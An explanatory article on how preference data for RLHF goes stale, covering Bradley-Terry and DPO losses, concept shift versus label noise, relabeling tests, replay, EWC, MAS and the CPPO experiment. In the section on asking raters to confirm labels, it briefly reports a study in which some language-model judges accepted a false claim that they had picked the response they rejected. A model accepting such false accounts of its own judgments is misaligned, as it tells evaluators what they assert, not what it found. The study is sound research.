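# Continual learning, relabeling and retirement of older preference data

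## What makes a preference dataset stale?

A preference dataset is stale to the degree that its comparisons no longer match current raters' judgments or the way current models write. Developers use these datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually the last stage of training a chatbot, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers keep them and train on them again, often alongside much newer ones. Meanwhile, guidelines change, raters come and go, and the current model writes differently from the one that produced the old answers.

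Preference data arrives in batches, each collected with one set of guidelines, one pool of raters and one set of models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over roughly six weeks. Buyers tend to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a larger effort, with 14 weekly batches and over a million comparisons.

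### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a rater preferred. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, the other ends in "it's basically just physics", and the rater picks the explanation. The label is relative, so the pair carries information about which response was better even if both are wrong or both are right.

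A reward model, normally a language model with one extra output layer, is trained on these labels to take a prompt and a response and return a single score. During reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model in training) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Because the reward model stands in for the raters throughout, the policy can learn preferences that the raters no longer hold.

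The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into strengths. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

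−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

Suppose raters compare the same two responses many times, and a share q of the votes goes to y₁. If the model's scores for the two responses differ by d, the average loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). Its derivative is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q. The fitted model therefore reproduces the share of votes for y₁, regardless of who cast them or when.

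Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known mathematical form of the policy that best balances reward and penalty. They rearranged it to get a score from the policy's own probabilities, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model it must stay close to, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's.) Using this score in the Bradley-Terry loss turns policy training into a classification problem on the preference pairs.

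### Where the date drops out

Rafailov and colleagues describe their training data as a "static dataset" of comparisons, all sampled from one preference distribution. This is the stationarity assumption, which means that the chance that raters prefer one given response to another stays the same for as long as anyone collects and uses the labels. The assumption enters the loss in two places. The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response, so the same response cannot have one score for 2024 and another for 2026. The average also gives every pair the same weight. As a result, shuffling the dates on the labels does not change the loss.

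The date a label was collected is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer a response to the alternatives, with each hidden context weighted by its share of the data. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, and real datasets have neither. Still, if the hidden context is the date, the shares of old and new labels depend on budgets and delivery schedules, and those shares help decide which response ranks higher.

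Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) write in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that an unmodelled change in preferences looks like label noise to the training algorithm. They instead propose a time-dependent Bradley-Terry model, in which the score also varies with the date. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labeling, which he considers a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

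### Covariate shift, concept shift and label noise

To see what can go out of date, write p_t for the distribution of the data at time t and split it in two:

p_t(x, y₁, y₂, label) = p_t(x, y₁, y₂) × p_t(label | x, y₁, y₂).

The factor p_t(x, y₁, y₂) describes which prompts and responses turn up, and p_t(label | x, y₁, y₂) describes how raters judge a given pair. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications on data that changes over time, makes the same split and notes that either factor can change alone or both can change together. Much of that literature calls all of these changes "concept drift". The narrower names covariate shift (a change in the inputs alone) and concept shift (a change in the relation between inputs and labels) come from a scheme by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, described in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream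 Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). The scheme also has a type for changes in class proportions alone, but this hardly applies to preference pairs, since which response counts as y₁ is arbitrary.

Under covariate shift, every old label is still correct, but the labeled responses may differ from the ones the reward model now has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem in RLHF. The developer fits the reward model to pairs from the starting policy, and the policy's responses look less and less like those pairs as reinforcement learning goes on. If no setting of the reward model's parameters can match human judgment everywhere, the setting that fits the old responses best may not be the best for the new ones. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would then not guarantee the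 best final policy. DPO can have a similar mismatch between its reference model and the model that wrote the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the pairs as the reference when they can, and otherwise first train the reference on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch.

Concept shift occurs when the judgment itself changes, so that the same prompt with the same two responses would get a different label today. Collecting more labels of the old kind makes the problem worse, because each one adds weight to the earlier judgment.

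Label noise is the disagreement that would appear even if raters labelled a pair twice under the same conditions. It is part of p_t(label | x, y₁, y₂) at any single date. Where that probability is 80%, one label in five goes the other way even without drift. Some of this noise comes from how people collect the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists greetings and routine facts on which raters have no real view, time pressure that pushes them toward superficial cues, and forms that require a choice even when raters are unsure.

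According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, fluctuations in raters' condition average out as labels accumulate if they are independent across raters and over time and centre on a stable preference. If the fluctuations lean the same way for an extended period, averaging does not remove them.

The three causes can be hard to separate in a real collection. Over Llama 2's batches, the share of comparisons that raters marked as negligibly better or unsure rose dramatically, and the share of strong preferences fell. Meta attributes this to its models improving, which left raters choosing between two good responses. In Bradley-Terry terms, the score gaps had shrunk toward zero, so covariate shift had made the labels noisier without any change in standards. The causes are even harder to separate across public datasets from different makers. *When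 In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across several of these datasets and found that prompts, response sources and labeling policies all differed at once, so no single difference could account for the loss of accuracy.

### The usual causes

- New raters bring other habits and views, so the pool's labels can change although no single person has changed their mind.
- New guidelines ask raters to prefer something else. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, say that safety data can go out of date as guidelines follow changes in model capabilities and user behavior.
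- Raters themselves change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people in repeated sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and on average they changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, through some mixture of noise and real reconsideration.
- Public attitudes move, with new information or social trends.
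- Newer models write different responses. The team behind *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a social chatbot in commercial use, went through 15 model versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and rebuilt part of its training data from recent user traffic at each update.

New raters, new guidelines, new attitudes and raters' real changes of mind all change the judgments, causing concept shift. Newer models change the pairs being judged, causing covariate shift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates annotator drift, which it treats with calibration tasks and periodic audits, from distribution shift, which it treats with further data collection.

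### A running example

Suppose a developer holds 1,100 preference pairs on two topics. Each pair on topic A compares a cautious answer with a direct one. The old batch has 700 labels on this topic, 80% of them for the cautious answer. After the guidelines change, a new batch adds 300 labels, 80% of them for the direct answer. On topic A, both batches have the same kinds of prompts and responses and the same amount of label noise, so they differ only by concept shift. Topic B is a rare kind of request. The old batch has 100 labels on it, 90% of them for a refusal, and the new batch has none.

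| | Old batch | New batch | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A: labels for the direct answer | 140 of 700 (20%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Topic B: labels for refusal | 90 of 100 (90%) | none | 90 of 100 (90%) |

A reward model trained on all the labels fits their pooled share. On topic A it scores the direct answer 0.49 below the cautious one, since ln(0.38 / 0.62) = −0.49, so it has learned the outdated choice. Trained on the new labels alone, it would score the direct answer 1.39 above. The 62–38 split it encodes was no rater's view, though it looks like a mild preference among noisy raters. Because both batches are equally lopsided, the direct answer would pull ahead only once the new labels outnumbered the old ones, which would take more than 400 additional new labels.

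The policy can amplify the mistake. In the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, the best policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the best policy gives the direct answer 38% of the time when β = 1 and less than 1% of the time when β = 0.1.

An ordinary accuracy check would miss this. On topic A, a model that favors the cautious answer agrees with 62% of the pooled labels, and one that favors the direct answer agrees with 38%. A developer who tests on a random sample of the pool would therefore keep the outdated, cautious model, although it agrees with only 20% of the new labels.

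### The remedies

Continual reward-model training updates one reward model on each new batch of data instead of retraining from scratch on the whole pool. This can cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on earlier data. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports partial forgetting after DPO on one objective and then another. Developers can limit forgetting with replay, which mixes a stored sample of old pairs into the new ones.

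Discounting multiplies a pair's weight in the loss by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of age. A pair three steps older than the newest counts γ³ as much.

Retirement removes an old batch from training. A developer can retire a batch for one use and keep it for another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round of work on the models, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data it had but used only the latest batches for DPO.

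When current raters relabel old data, they compare the two original responses to a prompt under today's guidelines. Their label replaces the old one, and the prompt and responses stay the same.

A language model can also relabel the data by applying written rules. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) does this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The method picks the five most critical rules for each pair, relabels the pair, and trains a reward model on the new labels.

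Each remedy can be judged by which shift it corrects and what it can lose. On topic A, the old labels outnumber those that reflect the current view, so a remedy has to down-weight or replace them. On topic B, the old labels are the only evidence, so the dataset doesn't show whether current raters would still prefer the refusal.

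## How can real drift be told apart from noisy labels?

On topic A of the running example, 62% of the pooled labels favor the cautious answer. A bug in the labeling software could produce the same share without any change in raters' judgment. If raters favor the cautious answer 80% of the time and the bug swaps 30% of the labels at random, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels favor it. A reward model therefore learns the same scores from both pools, even though raters still want the cautious answer after the bug, while the change of guidelines makes it outdated.

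A single changed label is even weaker evidence of drift. If a share q of raters would pick y₁, two independent labels on the pair disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For pairs that split raters 80–20, that means 32% of labels would change on a second pass even if no rater's view had changed. The same ambiguity arises when monitoring other kinds of machine learning. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a detector that tracks only the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted data from real drift, and therefore adds the option of returning to an earlier model instead of retraining.

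### What goes wrong when noise passes for drift

Discounting or retiring old labels leaves less data to average out noise. If topic A had not drifted, retiring its 700 old labels would leave 300, and the sampling error in the estimated vote share would grow by about 80%. Topic B would lose all its labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noise-free versions. The scaling trend it studies still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that noise of this size may take more samples to average out.

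When preferences are stable, relabeling only replaces one random draw with another. On a stable 80–20 topic, 16% of the labels would move from the majority side to the minority side and another 16% would move back. The developer would pay for a second set of labels and end up with the same split. Keeping both labels on each pair would at least reduce the error. Continual training on the newest batch would pull the scores toward whichever answers happened to win in that batch, and would risk forgetting for no gain. A language model that relabels the pairs may answer consistently where raters split, which hides the noise without making the labels more accurate.

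It is just as easy to mistake real drift for noise. Noise filters typically look for labels that disagree with the majority. On topic A, 240 of the 380 labels in the minority come from the new batch, so such a filter would delete most of the evidence for the current view.

### Labeling old pairs a second time

In the basic test, the developer has current raters label a random sample of old pairs without seeing the old labels, and measures the share of labels that differ. The developer also has raters label some pairs twice under the same guidelines, with the same rater pool and in the same period. The share of those labels that differ is the noise flip rate, f0. Let d be the share of old pairs whose preferred side has really changed.

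If the preferred side is the same as before, the old and new labels differ with probability f0. If it has reversed, so that a share q for y₁ has become 1 − q, the labels differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 − f0. Adding the two groups gives

observed flips = (1 − d) f0 + d (1 − f0) = f0 + d(1 − 2 f0),

and therefore

d = (observed flips − f0) / (1 − 2 f0).

Suppose the flip rate from noise alone, f0, is 0.25, and 70 of 200 relabeled pairs flip, a rate of 0.35. Then the estimated share of changed pairs is d = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Noise alone would have flipped about 50 pairs. The other 20 flips imply about 40 changed pairs, because each changed pair adds only half a flip on average.

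The estimate is rough. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.034, and dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 0.067. If the developer knows f0 exactly, the 95% interval for d runs from about 7% to 33%. If f0 comes from a separate sample of 200 pairs, the interval widens to about 5% to 35%. Estimating d to within five percentage points would take about 1,400 pairs, even with f0 known. Noisier topics need more pairs, since at f0 = 0.40 any error in the observed rate becomes five times as large in d.

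On topic A, where every pair has reversed, relabeling would flip 68% of the labels. With f0 at 32%, the formula correctly gives d = 0.36 / 0.36 = 1. About a third of the old labels would come back unchanged despite the complete reversal.

The sample has to be random. A developer who relabels only suspicious-looking pairs will find many flips whether or not anything has drifted. On a stable topic A, the 20% of labels that favor the direct answer would flip 80% of the time. (Which pairs are worth relabeling in full is a different question, which comes up with that remedy.)

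The formula makes two simplifications that can mislead. It assumes that a preference either stays the same or reverses with the same strength. If support for the cautious answer fell from 80% to 60%, that answer would still be preferred, yet 44% of labels would flip and the formula would estimate d at one third. It also uses a single f0 for all pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, with 39% for HH-RLHF, and argues that it depends on the pair, with more disagreement on ambiguous prompts. In the whole old batch of the running example, where topic A reversed and topic B is assumed unchanged, the average f0 is 0.30 and 62% of labels flip, so the formula estimates d at 80% when the true value is 87.5%. Running the test separately for each topic avoids this error.

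The direction of the flips also helps distinguish drift from noise, and it doesn't require f0. Two labels collected under the same conditions are interchangeable, so noise should flip about as many labels one way as the other. Relabeling 100 old pairs on topic A would move about 64 from cautious to direct and 4 back, compared with 16 each way if nothing had drifted. A McNemar test compares the two counts to check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. This only works if the direction means the same thing in every pair, as "cautious" and "direct" do here.

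*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, applies this check to two annotators who each labeled 80 hidden repeats. The first gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first annotator switched three items to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second switched two to it and none away. The test found no significant drift, but the second annotator's two changes are too few for it to detect much. That annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day.

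### How noisy is one preference label?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot answers to their own past queries, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 51 times (68%). This gives an f0 of 0.32, the same as on topic A. They picked the same side for 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. With only 75 pairs, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. This f0 may also overstate the noise, since a second answer of "about the same" seems to count as a change.

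Different people also disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labeled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts.

The f0 in the formula has to match the comparison. When current raters relabel pairs that other people labeled first, f0 should be the rate at which different members of one pool disagree. The rate at which one person contradicts themselves would usually be too low, making ordinary differences between people look like drift.

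Most developers can't look f0 up. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have one person rate the same output twice. They used two exceptions, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, which contains scores from 100 annotators for how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales of about 100 points instead of comparisons, so rates measured on them don't translate directly into f0.

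The team looked for cases in which one person had rated near-identical prompts, and counted ratings 15 or more points apart as inconsistent. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which cases are included. It is 55% in an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 they had made one up on the spot from whatever stood out. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled view. These are interpretations, and because the team selected cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't show how common inconsistency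 is.

The PluriHarms results are more relevant to drift because they include both noise and a systematic shift. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, 24% of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. The individual differences cancelled out in the first pair but not in the second. A developer who rewords prompts or the rating question between two rounds could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in annotators' views.

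Removing inconsistent raters can also look like drift. Annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as more consistent rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of consistency uses the spread of a person's scores across different prompts on one theme, so it may count some real distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. Even so, if a developer filters raters in one batch but not the next, the labels can shift when no rater's view has changed.

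### Asking raters to confirm a label

Showing raters their choices and asking them to explain or confirm them would be a simpler check, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust it. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. In 42 cases the explanation praised features of the swapped-in response. In 69 cases it described the response they had originally chosen, so some memory of that choice remained.

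This is choice blindness, which psychologists first found with photographs of faces. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't measure f0. Unlike in ordinary labeling, the participants had to write explanations and saw only one response while doing so. Still, the experiment suggests that a rater's confirmation is poor evidence that the stored label is right.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges, telling each that it had picked the response it had rejected. Nine almost always noticed. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false account, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

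The human study also relabeled existing data, though not as a test of drift. Participants disagreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 43.9% of the time. Whether that is drift depends on f0, the flip rate expected without drift. Researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of the original data, which would make f0 0.37 and d about 27%. If f0 were 0.42, d would be 12%. The gap between 43.9% and f0 isn't good evidence of drift, because researchers are a different pool from paid participants and Wu filtered the pairs by length and similarity instead of sampling them at random.

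### Crossing pairs, guidelines and raters

The repeat test can show that judgments changed, but not why. Statistics alone often can't separate the causes either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests can't directly test whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and that telling simultaneous shifts apart takes additional methods. Preference data has an advantage because a developer can ask for the label again under conditions they choose.

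The developer takes a random sample of old pairs and one of new pairs, and has raters label each sample under both the old and the new guidelines. If members of the old rater pool are still available, they and the new raters both label the samples. Each comparison can then vary only the pairs, the guidelines or the raters.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Old pairs, old guidelines: original labels against labels from former raters today | Changes of mind among the same people, once f0 is subtracted |
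| Old pairs, old guidelines: former raters against new raters, both today | The change of rater pool |
| Old pairs, same raters: old guidelines against new | The change of guidelines |
| Same raters and guidelines: old pairs against new | Covariate shift, such as more near-ties or unfamiliar topics |
| Effect of the new guidelines on old pairs against their effect on new pairs | Whether the guidelines matter only for some kinds of response |

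Labeling 200 old pairs and 200 new ones under all four combinations of old or new guidelines and old or new raters takes 1,600 labels, plus repeats for f0. On topic A, if new raters choose the direct answer 20% of the time under the old guidelines and 80% under the new ones, the guidelines explain the shift. If they choose it 80% of the time under both, the cause is the raters or public attitudes, and rewriting the guidelines would not restore the old answers.

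*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses a similar design to study how individual annotators change. The same people labeled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a period of annotation work, and the researchers measured how closely each person's later labels matched their earlier ones.

Labels depend partly on who assigns them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the interaction between annotators. In its case study, stable personal tendencies and consistent alignments among annotators explained much of the disagreement, so ambiguous items explained only part of it. If three people label under the old guidelines and three others under the new, differences in their personal tendencies can look like an effect of the guidelines. Using many raters and assigning them at random reduces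 that risk.

The timing of the test also matters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that shared working conditions could make raters' errors correlated, which lowers the effective number of independent labels. The intervals above would then be too narrow. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, but running all the test conditions in the same weeks and repeating part of the test later is an easy precaution.

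A preliminary screen that needs no new labels is to train a classifier to tell older records from newer ones, with and without the label. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) did this for fraud detection and found that the label didn't help, as it should have if the relation between inputs and labels had changed. The label would help a great deal on topic A, where a pair drawn at random has a 30% chance of coming from the new batch, but a 63% chance if its label favors the direct answer and a 10% chance if it favors the cautious one. The method can't work on topic B, which has no new pairs to compare.

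### A test set for each batch

A developer can hold out a random part of each batch from training and score every later reward model on each part separately, rather than on one random sample of the pool. On topic A, the pooled model's 62% accuracy would then split into 80% on the old part and 20% on the new one, revealing the outdated preference.

If a model scores lower on an old test set after an update, it may have forgotten something or correctly followed a change in judgment. The developer can check by having current raters relabel the old test pairs. If the model agrees with the new labels but not the original ones, it has followed the change. If it agrees with neither, forgetting is more likely.

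Poor results from an old model on a new test set are similarly ambiguous. Current raters can label the new test pairs under the old guidelines. If the model's accuracy recovers, the change in guidelines caused the poor results. If it stays low, the model may be unable to judge the new kind of response, or the responses in each new pair may be closer in quality.

To rule out closer calls, the developer needs to know the highest accuracy any model could reach on each test set. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for its models. That bound is too low when the test set has one label per pair. On a pair that splits raters 80–20, two raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority side agrees with a rater 80% of the time. Agreement between raters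 equals the highest possible accuracy only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

### Why accuracy hardly registers swapped labels

Wu also trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping a random share of the labels. For the smaller model, accuracy on 8,552 untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger.

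Random swaps pull a vote share toward 50% but don't push it past 50% unless more than half the labels are swapped. In the example with the bug, 30% swaps cut the Bradley-Terry score gap on topic A from 1.39 to 0.49, but the cautious answer still wins. Accuracy only counts which response wins, so it can miss this damage. Statistical tests can detect it, even at 10% swaps, but they require several trained models or a clean reference, and developers may have neither.

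In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. But with 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. At the low end, a model that had reached 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%. The predicted probabilities also clustered around 0.5 as noise increased.

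Later results on tolerance to label noise are mixed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% replaced and to 0.757 with 50% replaced. Random labels are right about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels flips about 25% of them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DPO, which trains the policy directly, falls sharply as the share of flipped labels rises.

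Where the wrong labels fall matters as much as how many there are. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps left the learned signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses. Their picks were worse, and with half the labels swapped they were no better than random, although the model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates. Drift can be more concentrated than any of these swaps. On topic A it reverses every pair, so a model that tolerates 30% random errors across a dataset can still get that whole topic wrong.

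## How does continual training guard against forgetting?

In the running example, retraining on all 1,100 pairs gives the outdated answer on topic A, and training on only the 300 new pairs provides no evidence about topic B. Continual training tries to avoid both problems by updating the existing reward model on the new batch, with a safeguard that limits how much the update can disturb earlier learning.

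### Why an update forgets

Plain sequential training starts from the parameters that fit the old batch and minimizes the loss on the new pairs only. A mistake on an old pair no longer raises the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of input, a step that raises the scores of direct answers on topic A may also raise the score of a compliant answer on topic B, where 90% of the labels favor a refusal. Meta reported a regression in Llama 2 after training left out earlier samples.

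Developers can measure forgetting if they keep a test set from each batch. Let m(i, j) be the score on test set j after training on batch i, with N batches in all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, use three common summaries of these scores:

Last = (1/N) Σ m(N, i), summed over all i

Backward transfer = (1/(N − 1)) Σ [m(N, i) − m(i, i)], summed over i < N

Average performance = (1/N) Σ (1/k) Σ m(k, i), summed over i ≤ k, then over k

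The Last metric is the average final score. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier test set with the score right after the model trained on the corresponding batch, so a negative value means forgetting. Average performance covers the whole training history.

How much a model forgets seems to depend on how far its outputs move. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the earlier and updated models, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning on fixed answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement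 learning, which trains on the model's own outputs and therefore moves it less. In the image experiment, training on fixed answers chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The experiments concern policies, but they suggest a useful check, because a developer can compute this divergence without old data.

The obvious alternative is to retrain on all the data, as Anthropic did in its early RLHF work. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *CPPO* that this takes a lot of computation and can conflict with data privacy. They also describe developers who adapt an open model to a field such as games without access to the data it was trained on. Li and colleagues cite privacy as a reason for developing a version of their method that stores no old examples.

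Cost is a weaker reason to leave out older preference data when training reward models than when training policies, since Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all its preference data in every round. Privacy is a stricter limit than cost when the preference pairs contain users' own conversations and the developer has promised to delete them.

### Replay

Replay is possible only if the developer can keep some old data. A 10% sample of the old batch in the running example holds about 70 pairs on topic A and 10 on topic B. If the sample keeps the old 80–20 split, 14 of the 70 topic A pairs favor the direct answer. Combined with the new batch, 254 of 370 topic A pairs, or 69%, favor it.

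| Share of the old batch replayed | Topic A: labels for the direct answer | Topic B: pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| 5% | 74% | 5 |
| 10% | 69% | 10 |
| 20% | 61% | 20 |
| 50% | 48% | 50 |
| All | 38% | 100 |

The direct answer stays preferred until replay reaches about 43% of the old batch. On topic A, replaying a small sample of the old batch works like giving every old label a small weight, which is what discounting does explicitly.

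The mixing schedule matters as much as the size of the sample. If the developer fills half of every training step from the 10% sample, the 80 stored pairs together appear as often as the 300 new ones, and the share of training examples favoring the direct answer falls from 69% to 52%.

Ten pairs also provide little evidence about topic B. About a third of random draws of 10 pairs from the 100 would contain only refusal labels. The Bradley-Terry loss on such a draw keeps falling as the score gap grows, so repeated training pushes the model toward certainty even though one rater in ten disagreed.

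### Penalties on changing important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no old pairs during the update. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is the average, over the old data, of the squared derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to θᵢ. It is large when a small change in θᵢ would noticeably change the predicted labels. The developer computes F once, deletes the pairs, and keeps only θᵢ* and Fᵢ for each parameter.

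Memory aware synapses (MAS), a 2018 method by Aljundi and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty, λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², but measures importance without labels. For a reward model, which has a single score as its output,

Ωᵢ = average over old inputs of |∂ r(x, y)² / ∂θᵢ|.

A parameter counts as important if changing it would change the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no preference, but it does change the importance measure Ω, so how strongly a parameter is protected depends partly on an arbitrary offset in the scores.

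Both methods treat parameters one at a time, although changes to several parameters can cancel out or compound.

### Staying close to the earlier outputs

Two sets of parameters can differ widely and still give the same answers, so the developer can penalize changes in the outputs rather than in the parameters. For a reward model, this means adding the squared difference between the new and earlier scores to the loss. For a policy, it usually means adding a KL divergence between the new and earlier models' responses. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that EWC can be seen as an approximation to penalizing changes in the outputs.

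The developer has to choose the inputs on which to compare the old and new models. Using old prompts means storing them. The method known as learning without forgetting avoids this by using the new prompts, but the penalty for differing from the old model then discourages the changes that the new labels are meant to produce.

Computing KL divergence over every token (piece of a word) in the vocabulary also takes memory. CPPO replaces it with the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for only the tokens generated. For a round of 512 summaries, this cuts storage from more than a gigabyte to tens of kilobytes.

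### CPPO on two Reddit domains

The CPPO experiment uses a public set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues divided it into two parts, with 52,243 training comparisons from a forum about relationships and 40,291 from 28 other categories such as books, travel and cooking. They trained a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters on the relationship posts, then continued training it on the others, with and without the MAS penalty. They also trained a reference model of 6.7 billion parameters on all the data.

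| Reward model | Accuracy on relationships | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After relationships only | 74.4% | not reported |
| After both in sequence, without MAS | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After both in sequence, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Larger model trained on everything | 76.2% | 75.9% |

MAS reduced the drop in performance on the first domain from 4.7 points to 2.4, but lowered performance on the second by 0.1 to 0.2 points. With more than 45,000 test pairs on relationships, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, though the results don't include the spread across repeated training runs. Forgetting explains only part of the remaining gap to the reference model, which is five times as large as the small model and was already two points ahead of it before training on the second domain.

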